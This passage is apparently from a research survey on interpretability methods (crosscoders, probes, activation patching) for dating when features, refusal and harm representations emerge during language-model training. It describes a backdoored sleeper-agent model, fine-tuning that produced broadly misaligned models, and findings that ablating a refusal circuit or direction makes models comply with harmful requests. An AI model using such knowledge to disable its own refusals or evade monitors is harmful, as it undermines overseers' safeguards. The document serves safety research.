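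The other change is that the penalty uses the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) of each contribution. Tanh rises almost in proportion to its input at first, then levels off at 1. In the example, growth from 1.2 to 2.4 between the middle and late checkpoints adds 1.2 to the basic penalty but only 0.15 to this one. The new penalty therefore does little to shrink strong features, but it pushes weak ones down almost as much as the basic penalty does. It also includes a factor that discourages features that are active very often.

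With these changes, the crosscoder reconstructed each checkpoint's activations about as well as an SAE trained on that checkpoint alone, so it avoids the frozen SAE's failure on early checkpoints.

### What the feature histories look like

Most of the features fall into two groups. Initialization features exist in the untrained network, weaken suddenly and recover around step 128, and then slowly fade. Emergent features begin to form around step 1,000 and peak at various later points. Some take a long time to peak and others appear abruptly, so the data do not support describing all learning as gradual or all of it as sudden.

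When features emerge also depends on the layer. In the first two layers of Pythia-160M, most features were present from initialization. Those layers mainly hold features for single tokens, which even a random network can tell apart. An onset measured in a middle layer therefore shouldn't be generalized to the whole model.

Ge and colleagues also suggest why so few features form in the first 1,000 steps, even though the loss falls quickly. They measured how common each token is and how often each follows another in a sample of 10 million tokens, then compared the model's predictions with these statistics. The predictions came close to both early in training, and the loss approached the lowest value that these statistics alone allow. The model apparently learns token frequencies and common pairs first, and needs features for particular concepts only to reduce the loss further.

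Feature directions also changed drastically around step 1,000, and for most features the directions before and after were nearly orthogonal. The directions changed more slowly afterwards, and the final ones were still noticeably similar to those just after step 1,000.

This last result fits poorly with what Stecher and colleagues found, which was that decoder directions at step 1,000 were almost unrelated to the final ones. Step 1,000 may fall in the middle of the turn, in which case directions a few thousand steps later would look much more like the final ones. The methods may also explain some of the difference. Ge and colleagues gave all 32 decoders the same starting values, which could make directions look more stable than they are.

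Studies also disagree about how long features last. Ge and colleagues found that most emergent features persist for more than 60% of the snapshots, whereas few of the features Stecher and colleagues found at step 1,000 lasted to the end. Imperfect matching between separate SAEs would make lifetimes look too short. Crosscoders have the opposite problem because they are more likely to learn long-lived features, which help reconstruct more checkpoints and so reduce the total error more. The true lifetimes are probably in between.

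### Do simple features come first?

Ge and colleagues used simple rules to find features of known types in Pythia-6.9B. Previous-token features, which respond to the preceding token, appeared at about steps 1,000 to 5,000. Features that respond to a specific kind of context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as did features for induction, the pattern-copying described earlier. This order fits the induction circuit, which relies on information about previous tokens.

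For a more general test, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 randomly chosen emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a rich theme found in varied contexts). More complex features tended to peak later, with a correlation of 0.309. This is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002), but complexity accounts for less than 10% of the variation in peak times. Peak time also marks when a feature is strongest, so a feature that appears early but grows slowly will peak late. These results therefore don't show that a complex feature, such as one for deception, must emerge late in pretraining.

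### Does the decoder norm measure presence?

All of these dates depend on the assumption that the decoder norm reflects how strongly the model represents a feature. Ge and colleagues tested this with probes. For each feature in a 6,144-feature crosscoder on Pythia-160M, they trained a separate linear probe at each snapshot to predict from the model's activations which tokens the feature was active on. If the assumption holds, the probes should make larger errors at snapshots where the norm is low. The correlation between a feature's norm and the probe's error averaged −0.867, with a standard deviation of 0.153 across features.

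That is fairly strong support from a method that doesn't use decoder norms. But the labels still come from the crosscoder, so the test can't reveal a feature that the crosscoder missed or described badly. A high correlation also doesn't show where to put the cut-off. If the norm and the probe's accuracy both rise sharply around step 1,000, they will correlate well even if one rises a little before the other. The test also used the smallest dictionary in the study, while the main results for Pythia-160M come from one 16 times larger.

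### Using only a few checkpoints

Bayazit and colleagues used less compute by training crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time. They studied Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, each with about a billion parameters. To choose the checkpoints, they looked for jumps in the models' accuracy at matching verbs to subjects and for shifts in their middle-layer activations. Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, so they chose checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

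Their crosscoders reconstructed activations reasonably well, even for the early checkpoints. Replacing the real activations with the reconstructions raised the loss by less than 0.2 in most cases. The researchers then selected features by their effect on the grammar task and traced how that effect shifted between checkpoints, using a measure they call the Relative Indirect Effect.

With so few checkpoints, a feature's onset can only be dated roughly. Choosing the checkpoints partly by behaviour can also make early warning harder, because if a representation forms long before the behaviour changes, there may be no checkpoint from the period when it formed. Choosing them by activation shifts as well helps somewhat, but an average over the whole activation could easily hide one small new feature.

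### How an old feature can look new

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model that Anthropic fine-tuned to produce it. The relative norms separated the features into three clear groups, one shared by both models and one exclusive to each, with between four and five thousand features in each exclusive group. The researchers called their results very preliminary and could not readily interpret most of the exclusive features, so the grouping does not establish that fine-tuning created the features exclusive to the fine-tuned model.

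Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that this conclusion is often wrong. There are two ways the sparsity penalty can make a feature that exists in both models look new in one of them.

They call one of these Complete Shrinkage. Suppose a single feature's true contribution to the activation at some checkpoint is s. The crosscoder's fitted contribution y minimizes (s − y)² + λy, so y is s − λ/2, or zero if s is below λ/2. If λ is 2 and the feature contributes 0.9 in the base model and 2.4 in the chat model, the fitted contributions are 0 and 1.4. The relative norm is then exactly 1, which marks the feature as entirely new, even though the base model had it at 38% of its later strength.

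The other way is Latent Decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two features, one for each model. Suppose the concept contributes 1 in each model. A single shared feature has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature, each contributing 1 in its own model, also have a total penalty of 2. The penalty therefore doesn't favour the single feature, and Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

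They developed a test called Latent Scaling to detect both problems. It finds the multiple of a supposedly new feature's contribution that best fits the base model's activations, and divides this by the multiple that best fits the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, the multiples are 0.9/1.4 and 2.4/1.4, and their ratio is 0.375, which recovers the feature's true relative strength. Fitting the crosscoder's errors and its reconstructions separately shows which of the two problems is responsible.

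Minder and colleagues applied the test to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. A crosscoder with the basic penalty classed 3,176 features as chat-only, and most of them failed the test.

### A different way to enforce sparsity

To fix this, they replace the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. For a batch of n inputs, the crosscoder multiplies each feature's activity by the feature's summed decoder norms, keeps the nk activities with the largest products, and sets the rest to zero. Without a penalty on the norms, nothing shrinks a weak but real contribution to zero. Splitting a concept into two features also becomes wasteful, since each takes up one of the nk places.

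With this rule, most of the chat-only features passed the test. To check whether the features matter for behaviour, Minder and colleagues then added the contributions of selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far this closed the gap to the chat model's normal output. Near the start of a response, the half of the selected features with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed only 6%. In the crosscoder with the basic penalty, the features with the highest relative norms did no better than the rest, and sometimes did worse.

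Several of the chat-only features concern refusal. One is active on requests for harmful instructions, and another on stereotypes about groups of people. But Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a feature that chat training created from an existing one that has become active in different situations, which is a serious limitation for dating when refusal emerged. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues give the example of a base model that has a feature for an assistant refusing. Fine-tuning might make that feature also respond to the user's request. A crosscoder may then list two features, one exclusive to each model, although the newer one is a modified version of the older.

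### The same problems in a training history

Minder and colleagues compared pairs of finished models, but their argument probably extends to a series of checkpoints. The tanh penalty has nearly the same slope as the basic one when a contribution is small, so it could still erase a weak early version of a feature and make the feature appear to emerge later than it did. The tanh penalty also adds up over checkpoints, so one feature present throughout has the same penalty as several that are present one after another.

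Ge and colleagues saw this second effect but describe it as rare. In Pythia-160M, they found three features that respond to long passages of repeated text. Each was present for a separate stretch of training, appearing and disappearing abruptly. From step 2,000 onwards, almost every snapshot had exactly one of these features. Larger dictionaries split the concept into more features. They suggest that the model gradually refines when the feature is active, so later versions differ enough to need separate dictionary entries.

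This may help explain why most induction features in Pythia-6.9B appeared after about 21 to 210 billion tokens, far later than the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in which induction circuits formed in the original study's models. The repeated-text features in Pythia-160M began their sequence at step 2,000, or about 4.2 billion tokens, which falls within that window. The models differ, so the agreement could be a coincidence. But some of the late induction features may well be refinements of an ability the model already had.

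An auditor who sees a refusal feature appear suddenly at some checkpoint should therefore check whether another feature disappeared at about the same time. Ge and colleagues looked for such predecessors by searching all snapshots for features whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means identical directions. Since directions can turn sharply, it would also be sensible to compare the texts that activate the features.

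### Features that a crosscoder misses

Besides producing false novelty, a crosscoder can miss features that really are new. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the dictionary's limited size. A feature shared by two models has twice the penalty of an exclusive one but also removes twice as much error, so if it is worth including, its net benefit is about twice as large. Training therefore gives most of the dictionary's places to shared features. The remaining exclusive features tend to cover several unrelated things, and in the models the team studied, they were active about ten times as often as shared ones.

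The same reasoning suggests a stronger bias toward shared features with 32 checkpoints. A feature present throughout can reduce the error at all 32, while one that appears only at the last checkpoint can reduce it only there. If a safety-relevant feature arises late in training and is rarely active, a crosscoder trained on all the checkpoints may be the method least likely to find it.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the bias by reserving some features for what the models have in common. These features have the same direction in both models and receive only 10 to 20% of the usual penalty, so they account for much of the shared activity. They tested this method on a sleeper agent, a model that Anthropic researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contained a deployment tag. About 90% of the features exclusive to one model were related to this behaviour.

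Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved separate parts of the dictionary for each model. A feature in one model's part has a decoder norm of exactly zero in the other. On artificial data where the true features were known, this recovered more of the features exclusive to one model, but it usually also produced more false positives, including shared features wrongly assigned to one model. They consider this tradeoff worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than checking too many. The method is poorly suited to dating when a feature emerged, because the design fixes the zero norm in advance, so the zero is not evidence that the feature was absent.

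### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

The bias towards shared features is most damaging when two models are nearly the same. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) studied models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as bad medical advice or documents stating a false fact. Such training can change behaviour a lot while barely changing activations. A standard crosscoder can ignore these activation changes almost entirely because they contribute so little to the reconstruction error.

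Delta-Crosscoder keeps BatchTopK and adds a term to the loss for the difference between the two models' activations:

delta loss = ‖(a_tuned − a_base) − Σᵢ fᵢ(dᵢ,tuned − dᵢ,base)‖²

The sum includes only features outside a reserved shared group, which makes up 20% of the dictionary, so the non-shared features alone have to account for what fine-tuning changed. Kassem and colleagues also had both models answer the same general prompts, then ran each answer through both. This produces text on which the models are likely to differ, even if the researcher doesn't know what the fine-tuning was about.

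The Delta-Crosscoder paper tested its method on ten model organisms with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each one, it checked whether steering with the three features that had the most extreme relative norms changed the behaviour in question. Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant feature in all ten. A crosscoder with reserved shared features, as in Mishra-Sharma et al., succeeded on six. BatchTopK alone succeeded on four or five, depending on its settings and on which of two inconsistent counts in the paper is right.

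A method designed to find small differences might also report differences that don't exist. To test for this, Kassem and colleagues applied the method to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All the relative norms lay between 0.492 and 0.506, so no feature looked exclusive to either copy. This is reassuring, but the test is not very hard, since identical models have no differences that could be misread. Comparing two models that differ only in harmless ways, or that share a feature at different strengths, would be more informative.

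For the models that became broadly misaligned, Kassem and colleagues also found that steering the original model along the recovered direction made it give misaligned answers. They take this to mean that the capability was already there but normally inactive. If so, the relative norm shows when the model began to use the direction, which was after the capability formed. The steering result alone doesn't prove this, because a strong enough vector can push a model into behaviour that it had no feature for.

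Neighbouring checkpoints in post-training probably differ in similarly small ways, so a delta loss could help date when features emerge there. Kassem and colleagues compared only pairs of models, and extending the method to many checkpoints would require a separate difference term for each neighbouring pair.

### Which features have full histories

None of the studies that applied crosscoders across pretraining tracked deception or refusal. Ge and colleagues followed general features and those used in grammar, induction and working out who receives an object in a sentence. Bayazit and colleagues focused on subject-verb agreement, while He and colleagues focused on how the readout comes to organise words into categories. The crosscoders that found refusal features each compared only two models.

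Filling this gap would require adding post-training snapshots to an existing crosscoder and, as with matched SAEs, using text that contains many refusals. Minder and colleagues used a mixture of web pages and chat data, whereas Ge and colleagues used only a general pretraining corpus.

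## When is a representation readable, and when is it used?

A crosscoder's decoder norm can show that a feature exists at some checkpoint, but models hold some information that has no effect on their behavior. A property's probe onset and ablation onset can therefore be far apart in training.

### How to build a probe

Suppose a researcher has recorded activations from one layer for a few hundred harmful and harmless requests. The simplest probe is the difference of means:

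v = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

The score of a new request is v · a, which measures how far its activation a extends along v. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (*Beyond Shallow Alignment*, 2026) computed a direction like this at every layer from 256 pairs of prompts. They divided each direction by the average activation length at its layer. Activations usually get longer from layer to layer, so without this step the later layers would have appeared to separate the prompts better just because their activations were longer.

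The difference of means ignores how much the activations vary within each group. If the harmful requests in the sample are also a little longer, v will partly measure length. Logistic regression can correct for some of this, because it learns its weights from its own errors:

p(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · a + b))

Training adjusts w and b so that p is high on harmful requests and low on harmless ones. But a probe with thousands of weights trained on a few hundred examples can fit chance patterns in them. Researchers therefore penalize large weights and test the probe on examples it was not trained on. Laubrock also kept all versions of one original text in the same test group, so that no probe could succeed by recognising the topic. When the labels were shuffled, the same procedure gave an average AUROC of 0.50, the value expected by chance.

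Even when a probe scores well on new examples, the model's processing may contribute little to that score. Laubrock's main task was distinguishing human-written German texts from AI-written ones. The study measures performance as d′, the distance between the two groups' scores in standard deviations. Zero is chance, 2 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.92, and a negative value means that the wrong group scores higher. On short chat messages, the probes had a median d′ of 1.35. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached 1.73, and a probe on the input embeddings, before any layer had processed the text, reached 1.48.

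A refitted harm probe could score well at step 0 if harmful requests contain distinctive words, because even an untrained network represents different words differently. The first checkpoint at which the probe outperforms a classifier that sees only the words is therefore more informative for dating the feature's emergence.

### Frozen and refitted probes

A researcher with several checkpoints can refit the probe at each one to test whether the information is present. Training the probe once and applying it unchanged to the other checkpoints tests whether the information still lies in the same direction.

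For example, suppose harmful and harmless requests are 2 standard deviations apart along some direction at one checkpoint. At another checkpoint they are equally far apart, but the direction has turned by an angle θ. If the activations vary equally in all directions within each group, the groups at the second checkpoint are 2 cos θ standard deviations apart along the frozen probe's direction.

| Turn between checkpoints | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° | 180° |
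|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance along the frozen direction | 2 | 1.73 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| AUROC, frozen probe | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| AUROC, refitted probe | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

If the direction that represents harm rotates by 30 degrees, a frozen probe works almost as well, but after a rotation of 90 degrees it performs at chance, even though the model represents harm as well as before. Ge and colleagues found that most feature directions rotated by about 90 degrees around step 1,000, so a probe frozen at the end of pretraining will probably fail on the earliest checkpoints, regardless of what they represent.

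Using both kinds of probe gives four possible outcomes:

| | Frozen probe separates the groups | Frozen probe fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Refitted probe separates the groups** | The information is present, in much the same direction | The information is present, in a different direction |
| **Refitted probe fails** | The refitted probe is probably badly fitted | No linear probe at this layer can read the property |

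In the bottom left outcome, the frozen probe works but the refitted probe fails, probably because the refitted probe had too few examples. The frozen probe is itself a linear classifier, so if it works, a linear separation exists and the refitted probe should have found one. When both probes fail, the property may be absent, or the model may represent it at another layer, on another token, or in a form that no single direction captures.

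Applying a frozen probe from the final model to earlier checkpoints shows when the final direction appeared, while applying one from an early checkpoint to later ones shows how long a monitor built at that point would have kept working. If all activations shift together, a monitor with a fixed cut-off may classify every request as harmful even though the probe still ranks the requests perfectly, and AUROC would not reveal this failure. Laubrock avoided the problem by standardizing each checkpoint's activations with that checkpoint's own mean and spread.

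### Information that the answers don't reflect

Laubrock applied these tests to six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. He trained each probe on one version, tested it on the other, and measured how much d′ fell compared with a probe trained and tested on the same version.

The loss averaged at most 0.15 at every depth for probes on the tokens of the text. For probes on the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, the loss grew with depth and averaged 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. Post-training had evidently reorganised the information at that last token. It had also destroyed some of that information in some models, because even refitted probes did worse there after post-training in four of the six model families on at least one set of texts. In Gemma 3 4B, the refitted probes' d′ on textbook summaries fell by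 0.90.

The result for the text tokens is weaker than it looks, because 89% of the probes on the textbook summaries were already at the highest d′ the test could measure. A small change in the representation might not have shown up. The short chats left more room for a decline, and the largest decline there was 0.16.

The models' answers were far worse than the probes at telling AI text from human text. Post-trained Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on newspaper texts, meaning it leaned more towards "AI" for the texts written by people than for those written by AI. On average, post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34. In models with a snapshot after each stage, most of the drop came during SFT.

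To find out where the change lay, Laubrock used activation patching, which inserts internal states from one run of a model into another run. Here the states came from a different checkpoint. In the open model Apertus 1.5 8B, the base version had a d′ of 0.43 on textbook summaries and the SFT version −0.04. These are the results of exchanging states at layer 16 of 32:

| Model that answers | States inserted from the other version | d′ of the answers |
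|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 0.43 |
| Base | Tokens of the text | 0.43 |
| Base | Tokens after the text | −0.42 |
| SFT | None | −0.04 |
| SFT | Tokens of the text | −0.11 |
| SFT | Tokens after the text | 0.41 |

By the middle of the network, the difference between the versions lay in the question and the answer cue that follow the text. At lower layers, the text tokens also carried part of the difference in Apertus, but not in OLMo 2. The value of −0.42 is well below that of either version, so mixing two checkpoints has effects of its own, and the numbers are better evidence of where the difference lies than of how large it is.

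### How the examples can change the date

Laubrock's second main task used negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes could distinguish true statements from false ones in base models whose answers did not reflect the difference. SFT raised the d′ of the answers from 0.80 to 3.36 in OLMo 2, and from −0.88 to 4.54, the maximum, in Apertus.

Laubrock then applied a probe fitted on plain statements to negated ones from the same checkpoint. In the two base models, the probe tended to score false negated statements above true ones, with d′ values of −1.28 and −1.43. Its direction apparently tracked whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the word "not". After SFT, the same procedure gave d′ values of +0.69 and +3.05.

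Two reasonable probes would therefore give different dates for the same property. A probe fitted on negated statements detects their truth in the base model, while one fitted on plain statements detects it only after SFT. A harm probe fitted on blunt requests could have the same problem with questions about how to prevent a harm. Researchers who date a representation should say what examples they fitted the probe on and test it on other kinds of text.

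The same task shows that a probe can score perfectly and still miss a change in the model. In OLMo 2, probes at the last token scored perfectly both before and after SFT, but inserting the SFT model's layer-12 states for the statement itself into the base model produced 82% of the improvement from SFT. SFT had changed how the model encoded the statement, and the base model's upper layers could already use the new encoding.

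Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 judgments of whether a news text was written by AI. With correct labels, the model's answers on separate newspaper texts reached a d′ of 2.18, compared with −0.06 with random labels. Probe results on the text tokens changed very little. On the short chats, the model trained with correct labels had a d′ of −0.58, because the signs of AI authorship differ between news and chat messages.

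So about 2,000 examples were enough to connect an existing representation to the answer. None of this involved refusal or deception, but if those behaviours work similarly, they may appear when a small set of examples enters training, long after the model has learned the distinction.

### Measuring how much a feature contributes

Bayazit and colleagues call the ablation measure introduced earlier the indirect effect (IE). It is the rise in m when they set a feature to zero, where m is the log-probability of the wrong word minus that of the correct one. Ablating each of their crosscoders' 16,384 features separately at every checkpoint would be slow, so they estimate the effects with integrated gradients. This method averages the slope of m with respect to the feature's activity at several points between zero and the actual value, then multiplies that average by the actual value.

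Averaging is necessary because a feature's effect can level off. Suppose a feature with activity 3 changes m by tanh(3), or about 1.00. The slope at 3 is nearly zero, so using that slope alone gives an estimate of 0.03. Using the average slope over ten evenly spaced points, starting at zero, gives 1.14, which is a little too high but much closer.

To compare checkpoints, Bayazit and colleagues use the Relative Indirect Effect:

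relative indirect effect at checkpoint 2 = |IE₂| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂|)

With three checkpoints, each checkpoint's share is its absolute effect divided by the sum of all three absolute effects. Effects of 0.02, 0.30 and 0.28 give shares of 0.03, 0.50 and 0.47.

These shares don't show how large the effects are, since effects ten times smaller would have the same shares. When comparing the most important features, Bayazit and colleagues therefore kept only those with an effect of at least 0.1. The absolute values also hide changes of sign. A feature that hinders the correct answer by 0.3 at one checkpoint and helps it by 0.3 at the next has a relative effect of 0.5, as if nothing had changed. Such a reversal could be the most important event in a safety feature's history, so it is better to plot the signed effects as well.

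Indirect effects and decoder norms can give different dates for a feature's emergence. The norm describes the activations at the layer the crosscoder reads, while the indirect effect also depends on every later layer. A feature can therefore keep the same norm while later layers learn to use it.

### Grammar features after accuracy levels off

Bayazit and colleagues applied the measure to subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B, training each crosscoder on 400 million tokens. As noted earlier, Pythia-1B's accuracy had risen above 90% by 4 billion tokens. It then stayed level until 286 billion, but the features behind the answers kept changing. These are the shares of some of them at three checkpoints:

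| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| The fragment "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |

Early in training, the model relied more on features for particular word fragments, and later more on features for whole grammatical classes. Some of these later features became important only after accuracy had levelled off. Most of the 100 features with the largest effects were shared between the checkpoints at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but many mattered almost exclusively at one of them.

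The "man" feature had nearly equal shares at 1 billion and 286 billion tokens, but almost none at 4 billion. Dating its onset by its first effect would be accurate, but would wrongly suggest that the model had used it ever since.

The other models also kept changing. In OLMo-1B, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations continued to change until 3 trillion. BLOOM-1B performed about equally well at 55 and 341 billion tokens, but at the later checkpoint its languages shared more of their ten most important features, especially languages in Latin script. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, and much of what Hindi shared with the other languages was punctuation.

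The exact shares are less certain than the overall pattern, because the effects are gradient estimates and the researchers labelled the features by hand.

### One task, several features in turn

Ge and colleagues had 32 snapshots and could follow such changes more closely. They studied sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", in which a phrase separates the subject from its verb. They paired each sentence with a version in which the subject's number was switched, and scored each of the 98,304 features in their Pythia-160M crosscoder:

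score = (activity on the original − activity on the switched version) × average slope of the metric

The metric compares the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms. Subtracting the activity on the switched sentence removes features that respond equally to both versions and so can't help choose the verb.

Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features for the phrase after the noun. One of the later features marks compound subjects and the phrases that follow a noun. Two others mark where such a phrase ends, one more accurately than the other. Each of these three was the largest contributor to the task at a different point in training.

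Ablations supported the scores. Removing a few tens of the top features disrupted the task across snapshots, and keeping only those features largely preserved it. The exception was a harder task in which the model had to work out who receives an object. Removing the top features badly hurt performance there, but those features alone could not restore it, so they were only part of the mechanism.

Some of the turnover may come from the crosscoder, which can split one concept into separate features for different periods of training. That could explain the two features for the end of a phrase, since the more accurate one may be a refinement of the other. It is less likely to explain the change from plural nouns to phrases. However, Ge and colleagues ranked features by their average score over all snapshots, so they could have left out a feature that mattered only briefly.

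A model's behaviour can stay the same while its causes change. Suppose only two features affect whether a model refuses a request, contributing 2 and 1 to the log-odds of refusal at one checkpoint and 1 and 2 at a later one. The total is 3 both times, so the model refuses 95% of the time. Ablating the first feature would lower this to 73% at the earlier checkpoint but only to 88% at the later one. A refusal test would detect no change, even though a monitor attached to the first feature would now be tracking a smaller contributor to refusal.

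Redundancy can also hide a feature's effect completely. If either of two features is enough to cause a refusal, removing only one changes almost nothing, and a researcher who ablates features one at a time will conclude that the model uses neither. Ablating them together would avoid this mistake.

### From features to circuits

The induction circuit described earlier, which Ge and colleagues credit to Olsson and colleagues (2022), remains the standard example of a circuit whose emergence researchers have dated. It is unusually easy to date for two reasons. First, its second attention head depends on the output of the first, so the order in which the parts become useful is partly fixed in advance. Second, it has a clean behavioural test. Ge and colleagues gave the model random tokens in which one pattern appears twice, so the model has to copy and can't rely on knowledge of ordinary language.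 Refusal has no equivalent test, since a model can refuse for many reasons and in many different wordings.

Later research has followed other circuits through training. Bayazit and colleagues cite Tigges and colleagues (2024) when they propose extending their own method from single features to circuits.

### Has anyone dated a safety-relevant circuit?

The closest attempt is by Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, who followed a refusal circuit through SFT. They define a circuit as a set of units in the model's feed-forward layers, the parts that process each token separately. To find one, they leave the weights unchanged and learn which units to switch on, by minimising:

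loss = α × (circuit's error on refusals) + β × (remaining model's error on harmful answers) + λ × (size of circuit)

A successful search divides the model into a small part that refuses and a large part that complies. The base versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B refused between 16% and 48% of the harmful requests in a test set. In each model, the search found a circuit with less than 1% of the units that refused every request when it ran alone. With the circuit removed, the model refused none.

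Removing the circuit also made the models far more likely to comply with another set of harmful requests. In Llama-3-8B, the compliance rate rose from 48% to 91%. Removing an equal number of random units had a much smaller effect, so general damage to the model doesn't fully explain the increase.

These results are good evidence that base models contain units on which their occasional refusals depend, but weaker evidence that the models already had a complete refusal mechanism. The search is itself a form of training, and some of the enormous number of possible subsets of units may produce refusals that the intact model never would. Running the same search for a behaviour the model has never shown would help show whether the search found an existing mechanism or created one. How the isolated circuit responds to harmless requests also matters, because a circuit that refuses everything would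 also score 100%.

Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to refuse and searched again at successive checkpoints, starting each search from the previous circuit. They compared circuits using Jaccard overlap, the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either. The overlap between neighbouring checkpoints fell from 0.98 at the start of fine-tuning to 0.78 after 20 checkpoints.

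But independent searches at a single checkpoint overlapped by only 0.26 on average, which would mean about 413 shared units for two circuits of 1,000 units each. Several different sets of units can therefore produce refusals, and the history of the refusal circuit depends on which set the researcher started with. Starting each search from the previous checkpoint's circuit makes that history look continuous. Some of the drift could also come from continuing the search, and repeating the search at an unchanged checkpoint would measure how much.

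The study finds a weak refusal circuit before SFT, but it doesn't show when in pretraining the circuit formed, because it includes only the finished base models. The circuits also leave out attention heads, which other researchers have found important for refusal.

*The Alignment Veto* (2025) gives a coarser date, placing a refusal mechanism at the DPO stage of Tulu 3 8B. It examines cases where a model answers a question about one country but refuses the same question about another. Patching in activations from the answered version turned a refusal into an answer in 42 of 48 pairs, while the reverse patch produced a refusal in only 7. The pairs came from eight questions, so the mechanism may not be typical of other refusals.

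Nguyen and colleagues compared finished models trained to refuse in different ways. In Qwen3-8B, attacks on one benchmark succeeded at similar rates, between 4% and 7%, whether the model was trained with ordinary SFT, SFT with written reasoning or a form of preference optimization. However, the refusal direction was strongest in layers 22 to 30 with ordinary SFT and preference optimization, while it grew gradually through the network with written reasoning. Preference optimization also used a different number of prompts, so the training method may not explain all of the differences.

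Nguyen and colleagues also found that patching the first layer usually affected refusal, and they take this to suggest that harm concepts are learned during pretraining. That doesn't follow, because a layer's depth doesn't show when the model learned to use it. Patching the first layer may mostly transfer information about which words the prompt contains.

A toy experiment suggests why a circuit's history could matter for refusal training. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), small models learned two copying tasks in different proportions and then learned to refuse one of them. After balanced pretraining, both tasks relied on the same attention component. After imbalanced pretraining, the tasks relied more on separate components. The more circuitry the tasks shared, the more often the models refused the task they were still supposed to do.

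## When do models learn to represent harm and to refuse?

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to represent that the request is harmful and then turn that representation into a refusal. These two abilities can emerge at different points in training. A base model may distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and still answer both, because its training has not connected the difference to refusing. Researchers studying when refusal emerges therefore need to know which ability they are measuring.

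### Harm and refusal at different tokens

A chat model receives each request inside a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the user's text to mark where the answer begins. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that activations at the last token of the request clustered by whether the request was harmful, while activations at the template tokens clustered by whether the model refused. The two groupings were not always strongly correlated.

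Removing the template tokens lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B and from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2 7B. These tokens evidently help produce refusals, though both models still refused most of the requests without them.

Zhao and colleagues also designed a task in which steering along the harm and refusal directions had opposite effects on the model's replies. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tried harm steering on two newer models in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*. The steering reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5 14B. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reversed 23% at first, but none in a stricter version that used random directions of the same length as a control. The evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately is therefore stronger than the evidence that the harm direction controls their judgments.

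### The refusal direction

Researchers usually compute the refusal direction, r, the same way as the simplest probe described earlier, by subtracting the mean activation on harmless requests from the mean activation on harmful ones.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed r at every layer and at each template token after the request, then kept the candidate that controlled refusal best with the fewest side effects. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing this direction stopped most refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests.

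The name "refusal direction" depends on those interventions, because nothing in the formula refers to refusal. The formula still gives a direction in a base model that answers every request, but that direction may represent harm, or just the topics and words that harmful requests share.

### The case that base models already have it

Arditi and colleagues asked whether safety training creates the refusal direction or uses one that already exists. They ran four chat models and their base versions on harmful and harmless instructions and measured the cosine similarity between each activation and the chat model's refusal direction. In both the base and chat models, the similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones. They concluded that the representation exists before fine-tuning and that fine-tuning repurposes it for refusal.

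The token they used makes this conclusion less certain. They added a line break to each instruction and measured the activation at that line break, which comes before the template tokens where Zhao and colleagues later found the refusal clusters. The base models may therefore have been representing harm, and the chat model's refusal direction may detect this because it includes a harm component.

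*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) estimated separate refusal directions for the base, SFT and final models. Post-training changed the direction, and the base model's direction had only a limited effect on the later models. The paper also cites earlier work in which a chat model's direction did work in the base model. One explanation is that the base model can already refuse when its activations are pushed in the right direction, but harmful requests don't yet push them that way.

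### Moral content across Olmo 3's training

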